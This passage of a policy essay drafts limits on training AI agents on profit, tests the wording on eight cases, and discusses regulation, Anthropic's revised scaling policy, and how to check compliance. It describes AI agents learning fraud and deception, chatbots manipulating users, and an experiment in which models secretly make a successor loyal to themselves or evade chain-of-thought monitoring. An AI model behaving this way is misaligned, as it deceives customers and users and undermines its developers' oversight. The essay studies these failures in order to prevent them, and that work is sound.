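2. its reward depends mainly on real-world results, and no reviewer has assessed how the agent obtained them;
3. each episode lasts longer than a day, in real or simulated time.

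This limit does not apply to research on isolated machines with simulated customers and simulated money, if nobody releases the trained model and someone outside the research team has approved a written purpose.

The year and the day are placeholders. Drafters would have to choose the business test and agree on a pass mark, perhaps starting from Vending-Bench.

Reward depends "mainly" on results if results account for more than half of the variation in reward from one episode to the next. This is a better definition than one based on the weights in the code, because a developer could make profit's weight as large or small as it liked by changing the units, such as by counting profit in thousands of dollars. It also stops the politeness trick from working, because once the agent is polite in every episode, all the variation in reward comes from profit. A developer can estimate the share due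 to results before the run by trying out the starting model in the environment, but should measure it again during training.

"Assessed" also needs a definition, because an auditor who misses 95% of subtle fraud has still assessed how the agent obtained its profits. Version 3 should count a review only if the reviewer scores the agent's plan before anyone knows the result, the score affects the reward, and someone checks that the agent kept to the plan. Farquhar and colleagues saw the cheating return when approval depended on what happened afterwards, which is why the plan should be scored first.

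The first condition has a gap, since an agent may fail the business test when training starts and pass it by the end. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by the finished system's ability, but nobody can confidently predict that beforehand, so they used computation instead. The developer can at least test the starting model and repeat the test at intervals during training.

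The developer could get around the third condition by dividing the month into thirty one-day episodes, which could make the shop worse. An agent that sells a faulty charger for $10 and refunds the money a week later gains nothing over a month-long episode, but it gains $10 in a one-day episode because the refund falls in a later one. The draft treaty closes a similar loophole by forbidding countries to split their AI chips into groups below the size that inspectors monitor. Version 3 could treat successive episodes as one whenever the same business continues across them.

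### The eight cases

The table shows how the drafts apply as worded, with the definitions above for Version 3. "Disputed" means reasonable people could disagree about whether the draft covers the case. The second column is based on the earlier analysis of which ingredients cause the harm.

| Case | What a good limit would do | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that ranks advertisements by revenue | Allow | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
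| Program that trades shares for profit | Allow | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Coding agent paid for each task a client accepts | Depends on the client's checks | Banned | Banned if the reward is in dollars | Disputed |
| Shop agent rewarded on profit | Ban | Banned | Banned, until the developer adds politeness | Banned |
| Shop agent rewarded on reviewed plans | Allow | Disputed | Allowed | Allowed |
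| Agent trained for release in a business simulation with play money | Ban | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Chatbot tuned to keep users engaged | Probably ban | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed |
| Model organism trained on simulated profit to study fraud | Allow | Disputed | Disputed | Allowed |

The trading program in the table can only place orders. If a developer gave the same job to a language model that could also post messages online, and rewarded it for a month's profit, Version 3 would apply. That seems right, because the model could spread false rumours about a company whose shares it had bet against.

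Version 3 gives the intended answer in five cases and leaves three in dispute. The coding agent is disputed because one client might approve a plan before work starts, while another runs the finished program once and pays. Whether the recipe complies with the limit could therefore depend on the client. The developer can avoid the question by keeping each task shorter than a day. For longer work, it would have to specify in advance what clients must check.

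When an agent trains with play money, the disputed term is "real-world". An agent that learns in a simulated shop to ignore refund requests may well do the same in a real one, which is a strong reason to cover such training. Drafters could write "real-world results or a simulation of them", but that could also cover long strategy games in which a capable agent earns and spends imaginary money and the developer wants it to win. Covering only simulations with people in them whom the agent could deceive would still include the board game Diplomacy, where lying is part of the game. Someone would have to decide which simulations resemble a business closely enough to be covered.

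The chatbot is the hardest case. Suppose it talks to a user for ten minutes, and its reward depends on whether that user is still subscribed a month later. The model's activity lasts ten minutes, so the episode is short and Version 3 allows the training. A critic could reasonably reply that the reward covers a month of the user's behaviour. If drafters counted the time until the reward arrives, the limit would cover this chatbot, but also a coding agent whose client takes thirty days to pay.

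The length condition also predicts harm poorly here, since Williams and colleagues' models learned to manipulate users within two steps. Without the condition, though, Version 3 would cover every capable model that a company trains on its users' ratings. That would be a much larger ban, with a different substitute and different drawbacks. Training on users' approval probably needs its own entry, because a developer can follow Version 3 and still produce a manipulative chatbot.

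### How legal texts deal with purpose

Legislators face the same choices. Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, prohibits certain practices outright. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the text. The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. The distortion must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

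*Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that a system is prohibited only if it meets all the conditions of a ban. Version 3 works the same way. Each condition exempts some harmless work, but a developer can escape the limit by avoiding just one of them.

The words "or the effect" stop a company from defending itself by saying it only wanted higher sales. The draft treaty instead deals with motive by presuming that a developer that exceeds the limits on training without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors can measure computation far more easily than motives.

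Both approaches suggest leaving motive out of Version 3's main rule. If the three conditions hold, it shouldn't matter whether the developer wanted a ruthless shopkeeper or an honest one. Purpose appears only in the exception, which also requires the developer to meet conditions that someone can check, such as using isolated machines.

### Effects that a developer can foresee

Effects are harder to use in a limit on training because nobody can observe them before training starts. Article 5 mostly avoids this difficulty because it applies to systems that companies sell or people use, not to training, and regulators can test a finished system.

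In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans, applying from 2 December, concerning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to produce this material. Nor may it do so if the system's design, training or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Users break the law only if they use a system to make the material.

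The bans therefore put much of the responsibility on the companies that supply these systems. Euronews (2026) quotes Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, as saying "we cannot enforce human behaviour here". The regulation's preamble says the bans should not prevent companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. So a developer may train a model that could produce the prohibited material, as long as it adds adequate safeguards before release.

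Version 3 could use foreseeability as a compromise between intention and effect. After the vending machine tests, a developer could foresee that an agent trained to increase its bank balance might lie to suppliers. But another developer, whose last three agents all traded honestly, would say it did not foresee this. Putting "foreseeable" in the main rule would turn that rule into a standard. The word fits better in the general duty of care that accompanies the list, where it could cover the engagement chatbot.

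The draft treaty shows how quickly a definition based on effects becomes a matter of judgement. An earlier version, *Article VIII* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, restricted any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make the models more capable or AI development more efficient. It also restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Few AI researchers could have been sure that their work fell outside these restrictions.

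In the November 2025 text, Scher and colleagues restrict only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make violations of the treaty harder to detect. They now restrict an improvement in training only if it raises ability "significantly" or cuts the computation needed "dramatically". They explicitly permit work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, if it doesn't advance general abilities.

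This is much narrower, but a researcher who finds a way to save 20% of the computation now has to ask whether 20% is dramatic. Under the earlier text the answer was obvious, though many would have disliked it. The treaty has a technical body settle such questions. MIRI researchers had still not proposed a firm boundary by June 2026, when *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) put the question of which research to restrict outside its scope.

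The lesson for Version 3 is to avoid undefined adverbs. "Mainly" is tolerable because it comes with a measurement. Without one, it would cause the same arguments as "materially".

### Where to put the thresholds

Instead of numbers, Article 5's first ban uses words such as "materially", "appreciably" and "significant", which regulators and courts have to interpret. Scher and colleagues prefer numerical caps where possible because such caps prevent disputes about wording. One of their precedents is the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

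They set their own thresholds in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that a computer performs during training. They would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require inspectors' approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without approval. They justify the lower figure partly on the grounds that hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident. Reaching 10²² FLOP would take about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. Reaching 10²⁴ on the same chips would take about two years.

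These numbers are easy to apply, but they would be a bad substitute for Version 3's business test. If training the charger shop agent took less than 10²² FLOP, the developer would not need permission to reward it based on its bank balance. For larger runs, the treaty would allow only techniques on an approved list. But the treaty's definition of training methods mentions algorithms and data, not rewards, so a developer could presumably use an approved RL algorithm to maximise profit.

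The caps would also have to be lowered as training methods improve, as Shah pointed out about compute limits in general. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives such progress as the reason for restricting research as well as large training runs. Version 3's threshold wouldn't need lowering for this reason, because it is based on what the agent can do.

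The treaty's middle band is worth copying. Version 3 has a single line, so a developer whose plan falls near it has to guess whether the plan is allowed. With a middle band, clear cases such as the shop agent rewarded on profit would stay forbidden, and an outside reviewer would have to approve the coding agent or the play-money simulation before the training run. The band would have to be narrow, or developers would need approval for ordinary work.

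The European regulation also settles some borderline cases by naming them. Its preamble says that changing the background or brightness of an existing intimate image doesn't count as manipulating it, and that cartoonish depictions fall outside the ban. It also says that, where national law allows the defence, people may test whether a system complies with the ban on child sexual abuse material, even if the test produces some. Version 3's research exception is broader, because it covers studying how fraud develops as well as testing for it, so it also requires containment.

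Drafters could publish the eight cases alongside Version 3, with an answer and a reason for each. An engineer planning to train an agent on play money would then find that case listed and wouldn't have to interpret "real-world" alone. If the drafters couldn't agree on an answer, they could note the disagreement so that the engineer would know to ask before starting the run.

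## Adopting the list, checking compliance and revising it

A well-worded limit has no effect until a developer agrees to follow it, but some people who work on AI safety think developers shouldn't make firm promises at all. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, speaking only for himself, gave 80,000 Hours two reasons. Research keeps changing what people consider safe, so a promise that looks sensible today may turn out to be useless or harmful. And a company that wants to get out of a promise can do so.

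His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that people make promises for good reasons. A developer may expect to be tempted later and want to make giving in harder. Rivals can hold back more easily if each knows what the others will do. Outsiders also need something specific to campaign for, because they can't check whether a company is "committed to doing the right thing, whatever that turns out to be".

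Shah's main answer was that promises don't work. He thinks someone clever enough will get around any rule written in advance, unless the rule is so strict that it has huge drawbacks. The use of a politeness score to get around Version 2 of the earnings limit is a small example. He would rather have outside experts study what companies actually do and judge them on that.

Even if Shah is right, experts who examine a company's training could still use the list as a checklist of what to look for, whether or not the company had promised to follow it. A promise would give the company another reason to comply before the experts arrive.

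### The reversal on alignment data

Shah gave an example from pretraining of how research changes. Two or three years earlier, he said, people liked the idea of adding more papers and blog posts about AI alignment to the training text, so that the model could help more with alignment research. Opinion has since moved towards filtering this material out. One reason is that a model trained on a lot of text about malicious AIs may learn to act like one. Another is that a misaligned model could evade its developer's safeguards more easily if its training text described them in detail.

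Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the first of these reasons in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four small language models from scratch, changing only the text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added made-up documents to the ordinary text, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

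Tice and colleagues then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The made-up documents covered situations like those in only some of the scenarios, so that the researchers could see whether the effect would spread to the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any further training.

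| Text about AI | Questions the documents covered | Questions kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, as Shah would expect, but adding examples of good behaviour helped far more and didn't require filtering. The benefit also persisted after further training in helpfulness and safety. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Its average score on general ability tests was about four percentage points lower than the ordinary model's. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also behaved better than the ordinary one after this further training.

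The models were small and answered simple questions, and Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat each training run to see how much the results vary by chance. They also didn't test the original proposal, which was to add alignment research rather than stories about good AIs, or test whether models use what they read to evade safeguards. They think developers may still need to filter out some material, such as detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's chain of thought.

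So a promise to add alignment research would have proved mistaken, and a promise to remove everything about AI might have too. Neither would have belonged on the list when it was first proposed, because nobody had done the experiment that the list's second criterion requires. That criterion makes reversals less likely but doesn't prevent them all. For example, good evidence would have supported a ban on rewarding any known cheating, but the ban would have ruled out inoculation prompting, which seems to reduce the harm.

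### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known test of a voluntary commitment in AI is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able, for example, to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards, which it grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

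Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models if its safeguards fell behind, and its *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of its scaling policy. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

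| Date | Version | What it said about pausing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind, except perhaps in an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Anthropic may also lower its safeguards if a rival is about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | No commitment to pause; the most demanding safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |

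Version 3.0 replaced the pause with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic calls nonbinding but promises to grade itself on. In Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. It kept the safeguards it already had.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that it was high either. Governments had acted more slowly than the company hoped. Some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels may also be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND report that describes security against the most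 capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that declaring a model to be above one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to slow down or stop, and that he felt enormous pressure to find that the models were below it. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure, which is another reason for revision that matters for any list of banned practices.

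Karnofsky says he never meant these policies to make one company pause while others raced ahead, and he points to the exceptions in the early versions. But he accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression of a binding promise. A commenter on his post recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment and saying he should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. Karnofsky isn't a neutral witness, since his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic.

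Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the pause. They came to prefer an honest policy to a promise they had never expected the company to keep. They still worry that rivals will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

Before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy came out, Shah had cited the policy as evidence that companies don't bind themselves. He thought the strong wording had been a mistake and that Anthropic was right to soften it. He trusts Google's statements more because Google's first framework never used the word "commit". Shah works at Google, but his comparison is fair up to a point, since a cautious promise is easier to keep.

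The policy also had some success. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers) to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so hard to misuse without something very much like the policy. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and a public goal gave them a reason to cooperate.

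That commitment was specific, and Anthropic could meet it by itself at a reasonable cost. For the higher levels, Anthropic promised in version 1.0 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 but, according to Williams and Freund, never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

By this measure, a promise not to show graders a model's chain of thought should be fairly easy to keep, because the developer knows what it has to do and doesn't need anyone else's help. Version 3 of the earnings limit is harder to keep, because its business test could produce the same ambiguity. If an agent went bankrupt in two out of five simulated years, a developer that wanted to train it on profit would say the agent had failed the test. Drafters should therefore set the pass mark and the number of attempts beforehand.

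If developers had to scrap any model trained in breach of the list, their staff would come under the kind of pressure Karnofsky describes, and some would avoid looking for breaches. A better rule would require developers to disclose the breach promptly, repair the model and test it again, and would leave the decision about scrapping it until the results are in.

### When the safer method becomes expensive

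Cotra feared that the agreement she had found would weaken once the safer methods clearly performed worse. When she spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2023, training required some human understanding, because people had to follow an answer before they could rate it. But she said developers were struggling to find contractors who could judge code written by models, and she expected developers to trust the models more as they improved.

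Requiring explanations hinders some kinds of work more than others. Cotra was more optimistic about getting a model to explain a business plan than about getting one to explain how a protein folds. Even so, she thought her own job of choosing which researchers to fund would be much harder if she had to justify every small intuition to managers who didn't trust her at all. A shop agent that had to justify every price would have the same difficulty.

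Some invented numbers show what a promise can do here. Suppose a practice has a 5% chance of causing harm of 1,000, so the expected harm is 50. Most of that falls on other people, and the developer itself expects to bear only 5. Breaking a public promise would cost it another 20 in lost trust. A self-interested developer will then use the safer method as long as the extra cost C satisfies

C < 5 + 20 = 25.

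The promise raises the value of C above which the developer would switch to the dangerous practice from 5 to 25. But society as a whole would want the developer to hold out until C reached 50, so when C is between 25 and 50, the developer has a reason to break a promise that other people need it to keep.

Shah is right that the promise doesn't bind the developer, but it still changes what the developer does for some values of C. The effect also depends on rivals. If another company has already withdrawn, the developer may lose only 5 in trust by breaking the promise, and will break it once C passes 10. Williams and Freund worry that companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse, which would make this loss of trust smaller.

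One response is to keep C small. Cotra wanted researchers to look for safer methods that are more competitive, and Karnofsky has a similar view of the "safety tax", which is whatever a developer gives up to be safer. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he compares the problem to solar power, which needed expensive research at first but eventually competed with coal on its merits. He also thinks a careful company can offset some of this tax by attracting talented people who want to work somewhere safe, but he admits that this may stop working if competition gets fiercer.

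Shah's account of how companies build models suggests another reason to keep entries easy to comply with. A model such as Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly damage something else. He therefore thinks outsiders should treat AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile, say exactly what they want done, and show that it won't interfere with the other requirements. Such a company is much more likely to adopt a list of five precise practices with tested substitutes than a list of fifty.

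Given Wiblin's point about coordination, a developer could also make its promise conditional on what others do. Karnofsky doubts that coordination is the main problem. He thinks several companies want to race, because they either don't believe in the risks or accept them, and would be delighted if a careful rival slowed down. If he is right, a conditional promise would help only among developers who already want to be careful.

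That may be enough for the least demanding entries, since a developer loses little by following them alone. Cotra made a similar case for outside safety tests in 2023. She wanted a few companies to adopt them even if others refused, because the public could then praise those companies and pressure the rest. For a demanding entry, one company's refusal may be enough to make the others abandon it.

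### The objection that the list is far too short

Researchers at MIRI would object to the list for the opposite reason. In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, on their book's website, they advise against "this entire AI paradigm". Developers train today's models with almost no understanding of what happens inside them, and the MIRI researchers think this makes alignment needlessly difficult. They point out that nobody knows exactly why Microsoft's Sydney chatbot threatened its users in 2023. They believe alignment researchers could spend decades studying existing models without needing stronger ones.

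Someone who accepts the MIRI view could reasonably fear that the list would give people false reassurance. If a company announces that it avoids the five worst training practices, politicians may conclude that the rest of its training is safe. On the MIRI view, the rest could still end in catastrophe, and the list would have made a halt harder to achieve.

The fear is reasonable, because companies like to advertise their safety and few people will read the list. Its maintainers could reduce the problem by refusing to issue certificates or overall scores. They could confirm only that a developer did not use a particular practice in a specific run, and state prominently that avoiding the practice doesn't make a model safe.

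That isn't a reason to do without a list. Even if the MIRI researchers are right about the danger, a developer that goes ahead anyway is still better off not training its models to hide fraud. They could blame the list for harm only if governments accepted it in place of something stronger. Karnofsky hoped in 2023 that if governments became serious about the risks, they would treat companies' voluntary practices as a minimum and go further. Governments haven't so far required companies to pause or to use especially ambitious safeguards, but this seems more likely to be due to a lack of political will than to too much confidence in voluntary policies.

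### What an inspector could find

Shah wants outside experts to study companies closely, and the experts could learn about a banned practice in several ways.

| Source | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code and settings | Whether profit makes up the reward; whether graders receive the chain of thought | A preference that people acquired by seeing the chain of thought when they rated answers |
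| Training logs | Whether the reward varied mainly with results; whether a run continued after a report of cheating; network connections | Anything the developer didn't record, or recorded and then altered |
| System cards and risk reports | Breaches that the developer has found and chosen to disclose | Breaches it hasn't found or prefers to keep quiet |
| Reports from staff | Deliberate breaches, and warnings that managers ignored | Accidents that nobody noticed |
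| Embedded outside evaluators | All of the above, if they have access | Runs outside the period or the part of the company they examine |

The reward code is the most direct evidence, but it isn't always enough. If a coding agent's reward is a client's payment for finished work, the code contains only the payment, so an inspector would have to ask the client what they checked. For Version 3 of the earnings limit, the inspector would also need the logs, because that version depends on how much of the variation in reward came from results.

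Good logs are therefore essential. Anthropic announced with version 3.0 that it aimed to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. OpenAI was able to find its own accidental breach only because it had kept records of past training runs and could search them.

Published documents are more useful than they may seem. Shah admires AI Lab Watch, a scorecard on which Zach Stein-Perlman rates companies after reading their policies and safety reports sentence by sentence. A reader this careful can notice when a company stops saying that it keeps the chain of thought away from graders. But the scorecard depends on what companies publish, and it also depended on one person, who Shah thought spent perhaps half his time on it.

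Staff can check a published claim against what they have seen at work. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gives many of its employees the unredacted version of each Risk Report and has an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its policy. If a report said the company had no profit-based environments, an engineer who had built one could report the false claim. The channel is less useful for accidents, since staff can't report faults they haven't noticed.

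Anthropic also pays for some outside checking, but little of it covers training. Each year a third party reviews whether the company has followed its main procedural commitments. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required an outside review of a Risk Report only if the model was extremely capable and Anthropic had removed a significant part of the report. Version 3.2, from April 2026, also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request such reviews and approve the reviewers. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists a section on the reviewers' access. Williams and Freund complain more generally that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

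Embedded evaluators could go further because they work inside the company. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI has since agreed to a four-month assessment by Apollo Research. Its questions about training incentives are close to those an inspector would need to ask to check most entries on the list.

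Four months is short, however, because an evaluator who leaves in March can't assess a reward that the developer introduces in April. Wiblin compared good oversight of AI to the way central banks supervise commercial banks, with well-paid experts in constant contact with each bank and its accounts. Shah said this was almost exactly what he would want. Cotra's version in 2023 had outside auditors testing a model at several points during training, not only at the end.

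Shah warned that even a promise to let in outside evaluators could backfire, because they may protect information less well than the company does. They might leak training methods that rivals would want to copy, or dangerous details about biological weapons.

Checking compliance with the list requires less access than a full audit. Redwood's test of whether a grader uses the chain of thought doesn't require an evaluator to know how the grader works. Similarly, a program could check whether a training environment has internet access and report the result without revealing the environment's contents. The evaluator would still have to confirm that the program had checked every run, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to establish.

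### What laws and accords require

Several governments now require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and says its own policy helped inform such rules. Williams and Freund say that SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk and that the European code calls for "Safety and Security Reports" with much the same content as Anthropic's Risk Reports.

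These requirements cover assessing and reporting risk, but they don't specify which rewards a developer should avoid or what a grader may read. The AI Act comes closest, because its Annex XI requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods and what they designed the model to optimise for. A regulator who requested this documentation could learn that a company had trained an agent on profit, but that training wouldn't have broken the law. The White House accord doesn't name any training practices either, although it provides for an outside assessor, whom a company could ask to check its compliance with the list.

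A developer could give the list some legal force by writing it into its own framework. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and to publish a justification for any material change. A company could still drop an entry, as Shah says, but it would have to do so openly. However, legal liability also gives companies a reason to promise less, as Google's caution about the word "commit" suggests.

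Legislators could also write individual entries into law. In Karnofsky's experience, a law is much easier to pass if it requires something developers already do than if it requires something nobody has tried, because policymakers care a great deal about whether a rule will slow the industry. By that standard, the limit on training agents with live internet access would be the easiest to pass, since OpenAI and Anthropic already follow something like it.

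### Adding and removing entries

The list needs to change as research does, but companies shouldn't be able to use revisions simply to escape it. As Karnofsky puts it, "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons". He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a company revising its safety policy should involve its board, announce the change and have a good reason. Anthropic decided for itself whether its reason for changing its promise was good enough, whereas with a shared list someone outside the company can decide.

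A small panel of technical experts from outside the companies would be the best choice. Shah's argument for auditors applies here, since the members would need time to learn the details and should not share the biases of people inside a company. Developers would have to provide information about costs and past training runs, but they shouldn't vote. The panel would also need steady funding so that its work didn't depend on one person's spare time.

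Anyone should be able to propose an entry, including employees who want to remain anonymous. Before adding it, the panel would ask for:

- a step-by-step account of how the practice causes harm;
- a controlled experiment in which changing the practice changed the model's behaviour, and a repetition by a second group;
- a test of the wording on recent training runs from at least two developers;
- an estimate of what the substitute costs.

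This would be too slow after a serious incident. The panel could then add a provisional entry on weaker evidence. The entry would lapse after six months unless someone had produced an experiment by then. Developers would probably accept a rushed entry more readily if they knew it couldn't become permanent by default.

The panel should remove an entry only if it has evidence about the practice itself. New experiments might contradict the supposed mechanism, or a better entry might cover the same harm. The practice might also disappear. For example, if models stopped reasoning in words, developers could no longer show graders a chain of thought. Sometimes adding an exception would be enough. A ban on rewarding known cheating, for instance, could exempt inoculation prompting.

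A rise in the cost of complying shouldn't count as evidence that the banned practice has become safe. If the substitute for training on profit became ten times as expensive, the panel could narrow the entry or look for a cheaper substitute, but the danger would be the same. A developer that could no longer afford to comply would have to withdraw from the entry publicly. Its board should approve the withdrawal before the training run starts, and the company should publish the reason, the cost it wants to avoid and the extra precautions it will take. The early versions of Anthropic's policy had a similar exception, but in version 2 it was in a footnote, and many people felt misled when they learned how conditional the promise had been. An exit clause should therefore be in the main text.

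Under this procedure, the panel would not yet add an entry on alignment data. Tice and colleagues ran a controlled experiment and estimated the cost, but nobody has repeated their work on a large model with the kind of training that leading developers use. Their best result also came from adding text, while the list is about practices to avoid. The panel could ask a developer to try the method on a larger model and, in a separate comparison, to leave out detailed descriptions of its own safeguards. That comparison would test the part of Shah's argument that the experiment by Tice and colleagues left open.
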